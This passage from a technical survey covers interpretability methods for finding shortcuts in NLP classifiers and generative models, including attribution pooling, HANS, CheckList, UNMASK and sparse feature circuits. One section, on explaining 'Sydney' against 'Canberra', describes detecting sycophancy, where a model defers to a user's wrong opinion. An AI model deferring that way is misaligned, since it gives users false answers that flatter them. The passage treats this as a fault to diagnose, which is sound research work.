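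$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f+b\bigr)$$

Here $W$ contains the weights of the final layer and $b$ contains its constants. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $Q$ has zeros in the columns of disabled features and ones elsewhere. The researchers then retrained only the final layer.

The clearest success came from the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, in which Ribeiro and colleagues had found the word "Posting". Many of the word clouds for atheism contained the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling about 14 of the 30 features lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion. One would expect removing a shortcut to cause a small loss on the original data and a larger gain elsewhere.

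Results on gender bias were mixed. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, disabling 11 features reduced a measure of the difference in false negative rates between men and women from 0.338 to 0.149. For abusive posts, the workers' choices made the bias worse. Some features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, so the workers judged them relevant and kept them. One annotator then removed every feature that involved gendered words, an average of 18 out of 30. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered F1 by 4% on the original dataset.

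Switching off a mixed feature removes its useful part too, which is a problem for the whole approach. The amount of work is also a problem, since BERT-base has 768 features before its final layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead, but they had not tried this. Even on another older type of network, their word clouds worked less well. However, the gain on web pages is stronger evidence than a list of suspicious words, because acting on the word clouds improved the model on new data.

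### Tracing artefacts back to training examples

All these methods explain predictions by the words in the text itself. Pezeshkpour and colleagues add the training examples that influenced the prediction. Let $I(z_t,x_i,y_i)$ be the influence of training text $x_i$, with label $y_i$, on the prediction for test example $z_t$. One version of their method, training-feature attribution, scores the tokens of the training text by the gradient of this influence:

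$$\nabla_{x_i}I(z_t,x_i,y_i)$$

The developer takes the most and least influential training texts, finds the highest-scoring token in each, and counts which tokens recur. A recurring token may be the artefact that the model learned, even if it doesn't appear in the test text.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested versions of their approach on 100 IMDB reviews that contained ratings. The best version listed a number among its top five tokens in 99% of cases and the worst in only 48%, compared with 78% for integrated gradients alone. A developer would get such results only with a test set that already contains the artefact, in this case the ratings. They name this as the biggest drawback of their approach.

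The method is particularly useful for detecting reliance on word overlap. In the HANS test set, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so highlighting words in the test pair can't show that overlap matters. Training pairs usually include some words that appear in only one sentence, so if the highest-scoring token in an influential training pair appears in both, this suggests that overlap matters. With the best version of the method, the highest-scoring token appeared in both sentences in 81% of cases, compared with about 17% for random tokens.

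In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, the researchers found cues that nobody had reported. They pooled scores over misclassified tweets, excluding words on a list of slurs and insults. Ordinary feature attribution ranked the full stop, "you", "@" and "the" highest, while training-feature attribution ranked "@", "white", "trash" and "!" highest. Masking "white" changed 33% of predictions, "you" 14%, the full stop 12% and "!" 8%. Masking a random token changed only 1.8%, so the model did depend on these tokens. Some of that dependence may be legitimate, because "white trash" is an insult and "you" helps to distinguish an attack on a reader from a general remark. The punctuation marks are more convincing examples of shortcuts.

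BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, may also contain an artefact in the form of its questions. For questions like "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential examples tended to have the same form. Changing the question to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of predictions changed, so the model was apparently ignoring an important part of the question.

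Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether people can use such methods by planting adjectives, first names or pronouns in reviews and asking nine graduate students to identify them. The students found 47% of them with the combined method, 32% with integrated gradients and 4% when they saw only influential training texts. The study was small, and its participants knew there was something to find.

### Corpus studies from 2025 and 2026

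Recent studies have applied averaged scores to detectors of machine-written text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) averaged SHAP values separately for human and AI texts and concluded that many detectors recognise the particular AI texts in their training data rather than machine writing in general. In its error analysis, short texts, technical vocabulary and tidy formatting all misled the detector. Similarly, the model trained on newsgroup posts had learned who wrote to a forum instead of what atheists write about.

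*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested detectors on local news written by a language model told to avoid typical AI phrases. Among the AI texts that the detector caught, the words with the highest SHAP values for the AI class included "If", "interested" and "questions". These are hard to interpret separately, but they may come from closing lines that invite readers to get in touch. Clustering the texts would show whether the words occur together.

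That ranking covered only AI texts that the detector had caught, so it was unlikely to show why the detector missed others. In one text it missed, "Harding", the name of an invented tourist, had the highest score towards the human class. The study suggests that the detector had learned to associate specific names with human journalism. A single text can't establish that, but *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) also reports that specialised models rely too much on names and topical keywords.

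Function words and punctuation near the top of a ranking need extra care, because some attribution methods tend to favour them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared which words and positions different methods ranked first for the same classifiers. It found systematic preferences, and the method that disagreed most with the others was also the most biased. With BERT, the position preferences arose mostly towards the end of the text. The masking test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues is therefore valuable, because it showed that the full stop actually affected predictions.

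Ravuru and Srivastava use a large language model instead of attribution scores to propose patterns. The model reads training texts without their labels and writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so a pattern can describe length, word overlap or a combination of words in two sentences. A program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each pattern out of a sample of texts while trying to preserve the correct label, and the researchers measure how the classifier's output changes.

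For MultiNLI, the procedure produced ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and the length of the hypothesis. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. A pattern with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model relied on it. The ten patterns include several that neither a word ranking nor the vectors of Ebert and colleagues could represent. The method can also miss some patterns, such as differences in topic or style that are hard to express in code.

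The method also depends on which patterns the language model proposes. For sentiment, the edits confirmed none of the five testable patterns in SST-2 and none of the eight in IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, since the patterns consisted of sentiment words, which are genuine features. But BERT does rely on ratings in IMDB reviews, as edits by Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed. The finding therefore applies only to the patterns tested, which apparently did not include ratings.

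## Attribution findings compared with edits and behavioural tests

A high attribution score for a word suggests that changing that word would change the model's output. A developer can check this by making the change, as Ebert and colleagues did with their classifier of Wikipedia comments.

### Inserting and masking words

The comparison used three lists of words. The first contained the ten words with the highest average attribution scores over all toxic comments in the training data, counting only the top five tokens of each comment. The second contained the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) for the toxic class. The third contained 13 identity terms from earlier research on bias, such as "gay", "muslim" and "black".

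Ebert and colleagues inserted each word at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic comments and measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose on average:

$$\text{change}(S)=\frac{1}{m|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(p(x_i^{s})-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the list, $m$ is the number of comments, and $x_i^s$ is comment $i$ with word $s$ inserted. A reverse test masked every occurrence of the listed words in 8,858 toxic comments.

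| Word list | Change after insertion | Change after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average attribution | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Highest PMI | +0.31 | −0.22 |
| Identity terms | +0.06 | −0.12 |

The attribution ranking was better than word counts (PMI) at picking out words the model reacts to. The PMI and attribution lists share five of their ten words. Among the rest, the PMI list has "nipple" and "lick", while the attribution list has "stupid" and "idiot". The effects of the PMI words also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between words, compared with 0.08 for the attribution list.

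All ten words on the attribution list are insults or swear words, which are genuine features of toxic comments. Adding "idiot" to a polite comment may turn it into an insult, in which case a good classifier should raise its toxicity estimate. The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to these words, but not whether its reliance on them is spurious. To find out whether the model ignores context, a developer would need to test it on harmless comments that contain the words, such as "Please stop calling other editors idiots."

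The average rise of 0.06 is the smallest number in the table, but it may be the most worrying, because mentioning a religion or a sexual orientation shouldn't make a comment toxic at all. The rise varied between terms, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a few of them probably had much larger effects.

### Test sets built around a hypothesis

A behavioural probe starts from a hypothesis about the model instead of a ranking. The researcher writes inputs on which a model that fits the hypothesis must give wrong answers. HANS, the test set by McCoy and colleagues, checks whether natural language inference models follow any of three rules, each a special case of the one before:

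- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails every hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails every unbroken stretch of its words. The rule wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced."
- **Constituent:** a premise entails every complete grammatical unit within it. The rule wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

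For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all, using only plausible combinations of nouns and verbs. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each construction required, so that unfamiliar grammar couldn't explain the errors.

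Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always correct when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It reached 39% or 49% on some other templates, so it didn't always apply the rules.

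The pairs could be difficult for anyone, so McCoy and colleagues also tested people on a sample. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), whereas the models made nearly all their mistakes in one direction. That imbalance is strong evidence that the models had learned something like the rules.

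Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, greatly raised most models' scores on HANS. Some of the improvement probably came from memorising the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT did well on a few of the omitted templates but got 0% on pairs in which a passive sentence entailed its active version. The added data still contained pairs in which a passive sentence did not entail the other sentence, so BERT may have learned to answer "not entailed" whenever it saw a passive.

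A test set like this is easy to reuse on later models. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each. On average, BERT scored 10% and RoBERTa 81% where the overlap rule fails, but RoBERTa scored only 30% and 41% where the subsequence and constituent rules fail. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3, a much larger generative model, performed about as well as RoBERTa on HANS when both were fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

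HANS covers one family of hypotheses about one task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a general procedure for writing such tests. It gives developers a grid with linguistic abilities along one side and types of test along the other, plus software that generates many test cases from a template. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises the three types of test. For a classifier of film reviews, they might look like this:

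- **Minimum functionality:** simple examples of one ability, such as "The film was not good", which the model should label negative.
- **Invariance:** edits that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as replacing one director's name with another.
- **Directional expectation:** edits that should move the prediction in a known direction, such as adding "The ending was terrible."

Invariance tests are the natural way to check for a shortcut. In one user study of CheckList, a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs in it, though they had already tested it extensively. In another, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

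The grid prompts developers to think of hypotheses but doesn't generate them. For example, a team would test whether changing "7/10" to "4/10" flips a prediction only if someone suspected that ratings mattered. Clustering reviews by their attribution scores can lead the team to suspect this.

### Patterns proposed by a language model

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, automates the search for hypotheses by having a language model propose text patterns. It has six steps:

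1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in small batches, without their labels, and writes candidate patterns as code. For MultiNLI, this produced 625 candidates.
2. Software and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, remove duplicates and fix or discard faulty code, which left 172.
3. Statistical tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, keep patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The ten with the best scores go on to the next step.
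4. A screening test looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The pattern passes if the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of a sample of texts. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, which doesn't see the original label, judges whether the correct label is still the same.
6. The researchers measure how the edits change the classifier's probability for the associated label. They count a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01.

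The edits confirmed nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten patterns with their average changes in percentage points, which appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
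| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both sentences, only one of them negative | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

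The odds ratios are a poor guide to what the models use. Negation in the hypothesis has the lowest ratio but affects both models, while neither model was found to use the pattern with the highest ratio. One likely reason is that this pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so a model gains little by learning it.

The evidence that neither model uses it is weak, however. The test had only 27 different pairs, compared with 421 for negation. BERT's average change of −7.4 points was larger than the −6.8 that counted as proof for another pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate a statistical power of 0.34, so the test would detect a real effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. It would be safer to call the test inconclusive.

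Several of the nine confirmed patterns are also closely related. Three are versions of word overlap, one is about length, and the other five all involve negation or absolute words. When a text contains several patterns, a single GPT-4o edit is meant to remove them all. One edit changed "neither... no one knows" to "cannot... is unknown" in a hypothesis about temples in Nepal, and deleted "all" twice from the premise. This removed four patterns at once, so the whole change in the prediction could be counted towards each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper bound on each pattern's contribution.

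Some of the change may also come from edits that altered the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits and found that five had shifted the meaning, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". On a more lenient reading, all 50 were acceptable. If one edit in ten changed the label, a model without any shortcut could lose up to ten points on average, which is as large as most of the effects in the table. RoBERTa received the same edits as BERT, and for three patterns its average change was below three points. The edits for those patterns can't have altered the meaning much, unless RoBERTa was insensitive to the change.

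### Insults, identity terms and sentiment

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults, much like the attribution list for Wikipedia comments. Six of the ten patterns UNMASK found contained identity terms, which the PMI list missed. Together they covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset, all except "male" and "female". Edits that removed the patterns lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 points. A stricter test, in which GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the others, confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT.

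The largest drop, 67 points, came from a pattern for "idiot", "stupid" and similar words. Such words are genuine evidence of toxicity, so with UNMASK, too, people have to decide which findings are spurious.

The edits confirmed none of the sentiment patterns. The average changes were below one percentage point, even though the patterns had odds ratios of about five. This doesn't show that BERT ignores words like "terrible", which a sentiment classifier should use. The edits had to keep the review negative, so they tested whether the classifier needed that particular wording, and a long review usually has plenty of other negative words. The result also comes from a single training run.

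Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain BERT's final layer on CivilComments, with data balanced so that each pattern occurred equally often with each label. Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 68.2% when they balanced the data by PMI words that had passed the same statistical tests. With another method of removing bias, though, plain PMI words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. They didn't compare the patterns with words from an attribution ranking, so it remains unclear which approach would find more of a given model's shortcuts.

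### Rewriting the highest-scoring words

Another study from August 2026, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, uses attribution to decide which edits to make. Metamorphic testing checks whether a system gives consistent answers to related inputs, which is useful when nobody knows the correct answers. Here, an edit that preserves a text's meaning shouldn't change the prediction.

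The researchers fine-tuned four classifiers, with 66 million to about 500 million parameters, on film reviews, news articles and software issue reports from GitHub. They scored each word and had a language model with 20 billion parameters rewrite the text in one of two ways. Ablation removes or weakens the highest-scoring word, for instance by changing "superb" to "good". Injection adds a word taken from texts that the classifier had misclassified.

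Two filters then discard bad edits. One requires at least some evidence, from a natural language inference model, that the old and new texts entail each other. The other rejects an edit if it makes the text much less probable under GPT-2, a sign of unnatural wording. An edit that passes both filters and changes the prediction counts as a verified failure.

Deleting the highest-scoring word changed 17.57% of DistilBERT's predictions on film reviews, but only 1.71% remained after filtering. Without the filters, a developer would greatly overestimate how fragile the classifier is.

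The study reports 2.30 times as many verified failures as with simple edits. The figure matches the ratio between the average rate for the guided rewrites, 3.70% of edits, and the average for deletion and two ways of inserting words, 1.61%. This comparison changes both how words are chosen and how the text is edited. A fairer test of attribution keeps the rewriting method the same and picks words at random instead:

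| Edit by the language model | Words chosen by attribution | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Injection | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Attribution gave a small but statistically significant improvement in ablation and made no clear difference to injection. Most of the 2.30-fold gain therefore came from having a language model write the edits.

People judged 74% of the language model's ablations to be natural and to preserve the label, compared with 19% of plain deletions. Among all edits that passed the entailment filter, they judged that 94.7% kept the correct label. The other 5% could still be a serious problem, because edits that change the correct label are the most likely to change a good classifier's prediction. They may therefore be much more common among the verified failures than among edits in general. The entailment threshold was also low, at a probability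 of 0.08. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." This edit passes both filters, but a classifier that switched to "negative" would arguably be right.

Even so, reading the failures revealed plausible shortcuts. Deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Deleting the word "bug" from an issue report often made the model choose the wrong category, even when the rest of the text clearly described an error. Relying on "(AFP)" looks more like an artefact than relying on "bug", since people who write "bug" are usually reporting one.

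### What a score can prove about behaviour

Attribution scores and edits can disagree even if the software computes the scores exactly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

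The theorem treats the use of attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value. The developer looks at the scores for that input and answers yes or no. Let sensitivity be the probability of answering yes when the output does change, and specificity the probability of answering no when it doesn't, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the developer follows,

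$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, giving 0.5 for both. If a rule detects at least 90% of real effects for every model, it must also raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some model without an effect.

Even in a model with one feature, an attribution score can differ from the effect of small changes to the input. Let the feature's value be 1 and the baseline 0. By completeness, the score is $f(1)-f(0)$. Suppose one model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Its score is 1, but small changes to the feature around 1 have no effect. Suppose another model's output falls from 0 to −1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises, passing through 0 when the feature is 1. Its score is 0, but small changes around 1 have a large effect. In both cases, the score depends on the model's behaviour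 far from the input the developer is asking about.

The theorem applies only if the feature can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the developer cares about. The possible models must also include simple functions made of straight segments, which neural networks can easily represent. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often developers would draw wrong conclusions about real models.

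Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used attribution scores to predict whether moving a feature by up to 10% of its range would change the output more than usual. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

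Applying these results to word rankings requires some care, because the proof relies on values between the baseline and the input. A word is usually either present or absent, so it has no such values, although the vector that represents it does. If a text consisted of one word and the baseline was its absence, completeness would make the score exactly equal to the effect of deleting that word. With more words, a SHAP score can still differ from the effect of deletion, because it combines the word's effects in many partial versions of the text.

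The theorem is also about the scores for a single input. A corpus statistic combines scores from thousands of texts, which may rule out some models that would mislead a developer who saw only one text. This isn't guaranteed, because averaging doesn't remove a method's systematic errors.

The gradient norm, which Ebert and colleagues used, isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, but their proof doesn't extend to removing a word, which is a large change.

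They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For example, to learn whether a tweet classifier depends on the word "hand", a developer can replace it in 400 tweets and count how many predictions change. If 10% do, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Researchers who plant shortcuts verify them in much the same way.

Using edits to test 30,000 words on 400 texts each would take 12 million predictions, far more computation than scoring a corpus of 10,000 texts with gradients. A sensible compromise is to use the attribution ranking to choose a few dozen words, then test those with edits.

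### What can go wrong with an edit

Edits also have weaknesses, and the first is that some of them produce unnatural text. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that masking can push predictions towards one class regardless of what it hides. Their image classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but it switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour was still visible.

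They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs ($P'$) and on clean ones ($P$):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\,\Vert\,P)=\sum_c P'(c)\log\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}$$

The bias is zero if the frequencies are the same. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of clean comments toxic, but only 3% with half of their words masked at random. The bias is then about 0.037, using natural logarithms. The drop might be partly justified, since masking also hides real insults.

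Missingness bias could account for some of the 0.34 drop that Ebert and colleagues found when they masked insults. About 90% of the comments in their dataset are non-toxic, and an unfamiliar input might push the model towards this larger class. Masking random words in the same comments would show how much of the drop is due to this bias. Missingness bias also affects attribution scores, since LIME and many versions of SHAP compute them from masked inputs.

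Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear function that adjusts its outputs, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the original inputs as closely as possible. This reduced the bias on images, tables and text, including medical exam questions answered by the generative model Llama-3.1-8B. Fitting separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked even better. However, masking important evidence should change a prediction, and a correction trained to restore the original prediction might hide some of that change.

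More natural edits, however, rarely change only one thing. To remove the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, for example, GPT-4o has to put the same idea in other words. The new pair may be harder to judge, so even a model that doesn't use overlap as a shortcut could become less confident. Wang and colleagues' synonym replacements carry a similar risk when a synonym doesn't fit the sentence.

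Deleting a cue may also not reveal a model's reliance on it if other evidence supports the same prediction. In the IMDB reviews that Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined, reversing the rating changed almost four times as many predictions as deleting it, so deletion alone would have greatly understated how much the classifier depended on ratings. Insertion tests whether a word is enough to produce a prediction, while deletion tests whether the prediction needs it, so the two tests can give different results for the same shortcut.

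An edit tests only the hypothesis behind it. UNMASK missed the ratings in IMDB reviews, for example, because none of the patterns it tested involved them. Attribution depends less on prior guesses because it scores every word in the text, including words nobody suspected. However, it can't represent the sentence structures that HANS tests.

The table compares the approaches, with costs taken from the studies where they report them.

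| Approach | What it finds | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated attribution | Words and groups of words that the model seems to depend on, without a prior hypothesis | Word order, length and overlap; cues that the attribution method underestimates | One forward and one backward pass per text for gradients, plus time to read the results |
| Inserting, deleting or masking chosen words | The size of a word's effect on predictions | Reliance on a cue when other evidence supports the same answer; unnatural text can distort the result | About 0.2 seconds per edit with filtering |
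| HANS and CheckList | Failures that fit a stated hypothesis, including those that involve sentence structure; requires only the model's predictions | Anything that the test writers didn't think of | Expert time to write templates; little computation |
| UNMASK | Patterns of length, overlap and word combinations, each checked with edits | Topic, style and patterns that the language model doesn't propose; the separate effects of patterns removed together | About $9.54 in language model fees for one run on MultiNLI |
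| Explanation-guided rewriting | Individual texts whose prediction changes after a small edit | Cues that aren't words; some failures may be correct responses to a changed meaning | About 4.7 seconds per edit, or 100 seconds per verified failure with ablation |

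## Aggregated attribution in generative models

Researchers developed most of these approaches for classifiers, which give each text one output per class. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product of $T$ predictions:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\;p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

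Before pooling any scores, a developer has to decide which of these predictions to explain.

### Which output the scores explain

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the developer specifies five things:

- the score, such as the raw output (logit) for a token, its probability or its log-probability
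- what stays fixed, meaning the parts of the input that keep their actual values and receive no attribution
- the output, which could be one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text, such as writing from left to right or gradually filling in a masked text
- the features that can receive attribution, such as the prompt alone or also the words the model has already written

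Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution, much of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If the developer holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, "black" gets the highest score. Both results are correct, but only the second shows which part of the prompt led to "noir". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from the first result that the prompt hardly mattered. A developer who made this mistake when investigating an invented fact in a summary might attribute it to the model's earlier words and never check the source document.

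To measure the size of the problem, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the formatting tokens of the chat template, much of it to the marker that opens the text. That marker occurs in every prompt, so it could easily rank first across a corpus even though it carries no content. The 29% would probably be higher for long answers, where most tokens have far more generated text before them.

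Holding the generated words fixed also changed the attribution ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared 56% of their top five tokens on average. Changing which output score was attributed had a similar effect. Rankings for a token's logit and log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, and rankings for its log-probability and probability had a correlation of only 0.47.

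Integrated gradients can rank tokens differently for a probability and its logarithm, as in the last result. Plain gradients rank them identically because the two gradients differ only by a factor, the probability itself. With integrated gradients, that factor varies along the path from the baseline to the real input.

Numerical error may also explain some of the disagreement. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and this choice can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically differed from the total change in output by 47% of that change. Freezing the choice of subnetworks reduced the error to 17%. Nguyen doesn't report how well two rankings agree when only the number of steps differs, so it is unclear how much of the reordering comes from the change of question. The rankings still contained useful information, since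 deleting tokens in the order of their scores worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the explained tokens.

### Which alternative to compare with

Suppose a user writes "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney" and the model answers "Sydney". An explanation of "Sydney" alone would probably give high scores to "capital" and "Australia", which make any large Australian city more likely. To find out why the model preferred Sydney to Canberra, the developer can explain the difference between them:

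$$m(x)=\log p(\text{Sydney}\mid x)-\log p(\text{Canberra}\mid x)$$

Words that favour both cities equally now score close to zero. If the model is deferring to the user, "I think it's Sydney" should score high. High average scores for such phrases over thousands of questions would suggest that the model relies on users' opinions when it should rely on facts, a fault known as sycophancy. Nguyen cites earlier research in which comparing two tokens also gave more interpretable scores than explaining one token.

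The developer also has to choose an input to compare against, such as an empty prompt or the same question without the opinion. Removing only the opinion isolates its effect, whereas comparing with an empty prompt measures the effect of the whole question. Pooling scores makes sense only if every text uses the same kind of comparison. An average that mixed scores for "Sydney rather than Canberra" with scores for "refusing rather than helping" would be hard to interpret.

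### Pooling over answers of different lengths

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For gradient methods, the attribution for the answer is therefore also a sum:

$$s_i(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_i(y_t)$$

Here $s_i(y_t)$ is the score of prompt token $i$ for answer token $t$. Longer answers tend to produce larger sums, so they count for more in a corpus average. Dividing by the answer length $T$ prevents this but dilutes effects confined to a few tokens. If a phrase in the prompt adds 2 to the log-probability of one decisive token and doesn't affect the others, its average is 0.4 in an answer of five tokens and 0.01 in an answer of 200. The sum is 2 in both cases, but it also accumulates noise from every token. If the noise in each token's score is independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about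 0.22 for the short answer and 1.4 for the long one.

Another option is to explain only the part of each answer that settles the question, such as the name of the city or the first words of a refusal. Every text then contributes the same kind of score, whatever its length. But the developer needs a reliable way to find that part, and would miss anything that affects only the rest of the answer.

Comparing two whole answers raises the same problem. If one answer has 20 tokens and the other has 60, and both average a log-probability of −0.5 per token, the totals are −10 and −30. The longer answer contributes three times as many terms to the difference, so it is likely to dominate the attribution. Averaging over tokens instead of summing would give both answers a score of −0.5.

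### Models available only through an interface

A developer who has the model's weights can compute the gradient for a whole answer with one forward and one backward pass. But many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. For these models, the developer has to use a method like LIME, which alters the input many times. Testing 1,000 altered prompts for each of 10,000 texts requires ten million calls. At one second each, they would take 116 days in sequence, or a little over a day with 100 running at once. If the average prompt has 500 tokens, the model has to process five billion tokens.

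These figures assume that the interface reports how probable the original answer is after each alteration. If it returns only text, the model has to write a new answer every time. Nguyen points out that the scores then no longer explain the original answer. New answers also vary at random, and sampling ten per prompt would raise the total to 100 million calls.

Smaller studies are more practical. Removing whole sentences instead of single words requires fewer variants, and 100 variants of each of 500 prompts take 50,000 calls. A developer who already has 30 suspicious words can edit each of them in 400 prompts with 12,000 calls. These words could come from an attribution ranking for an open model, although that model may rely on different words than the one being tested.

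### Sparse feature circuits

If the weights are available, the developer can attribute an output to the model's internal features as well as to words. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for the generative model Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders on its embeddings and on three kinds of activation in each of its six layers, which gave them roughly 600,000 features. A sparse feature circuit consists of the features that most affect a chosen output and the connections between them.

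The effect of a feature comes from an intervention. Let $m$ be the output to explain and $a$ the strength of the feature on input $x$. The effect of switching the feature off is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x)=m\bigl(x\mid \mathrm{do}(a=0)\bigr)-m(x)$$

For pairs of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they give the feature the strength it has on the other input instead of zero. Intervening on every feature separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per text. A gradient estimates all the effects together:

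$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\nabla_a m\cdot(0-a)$$

This estimate was usually good but too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients with ten steps. To pool the effects over a dataset of sentences built from a template, they averaged each feature's effect at each position. In ordinary text, where positions have no consistent role, they summed each feature's effects within each text and then averaged over texts. They kept features whose average effect was large, whether positive or negative, though effects of opposite sign can cancel in these averages.

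### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues used these averages in SHIFT, a procedure for removing shortcuts from a classifier. They tested it on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label just as well as occupation did. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer applied to Pythia's activations, averaged over each biography.

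SHIFT has four steps:

1. Compute each feature's average effect on the classifier's loss over the training data, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67.
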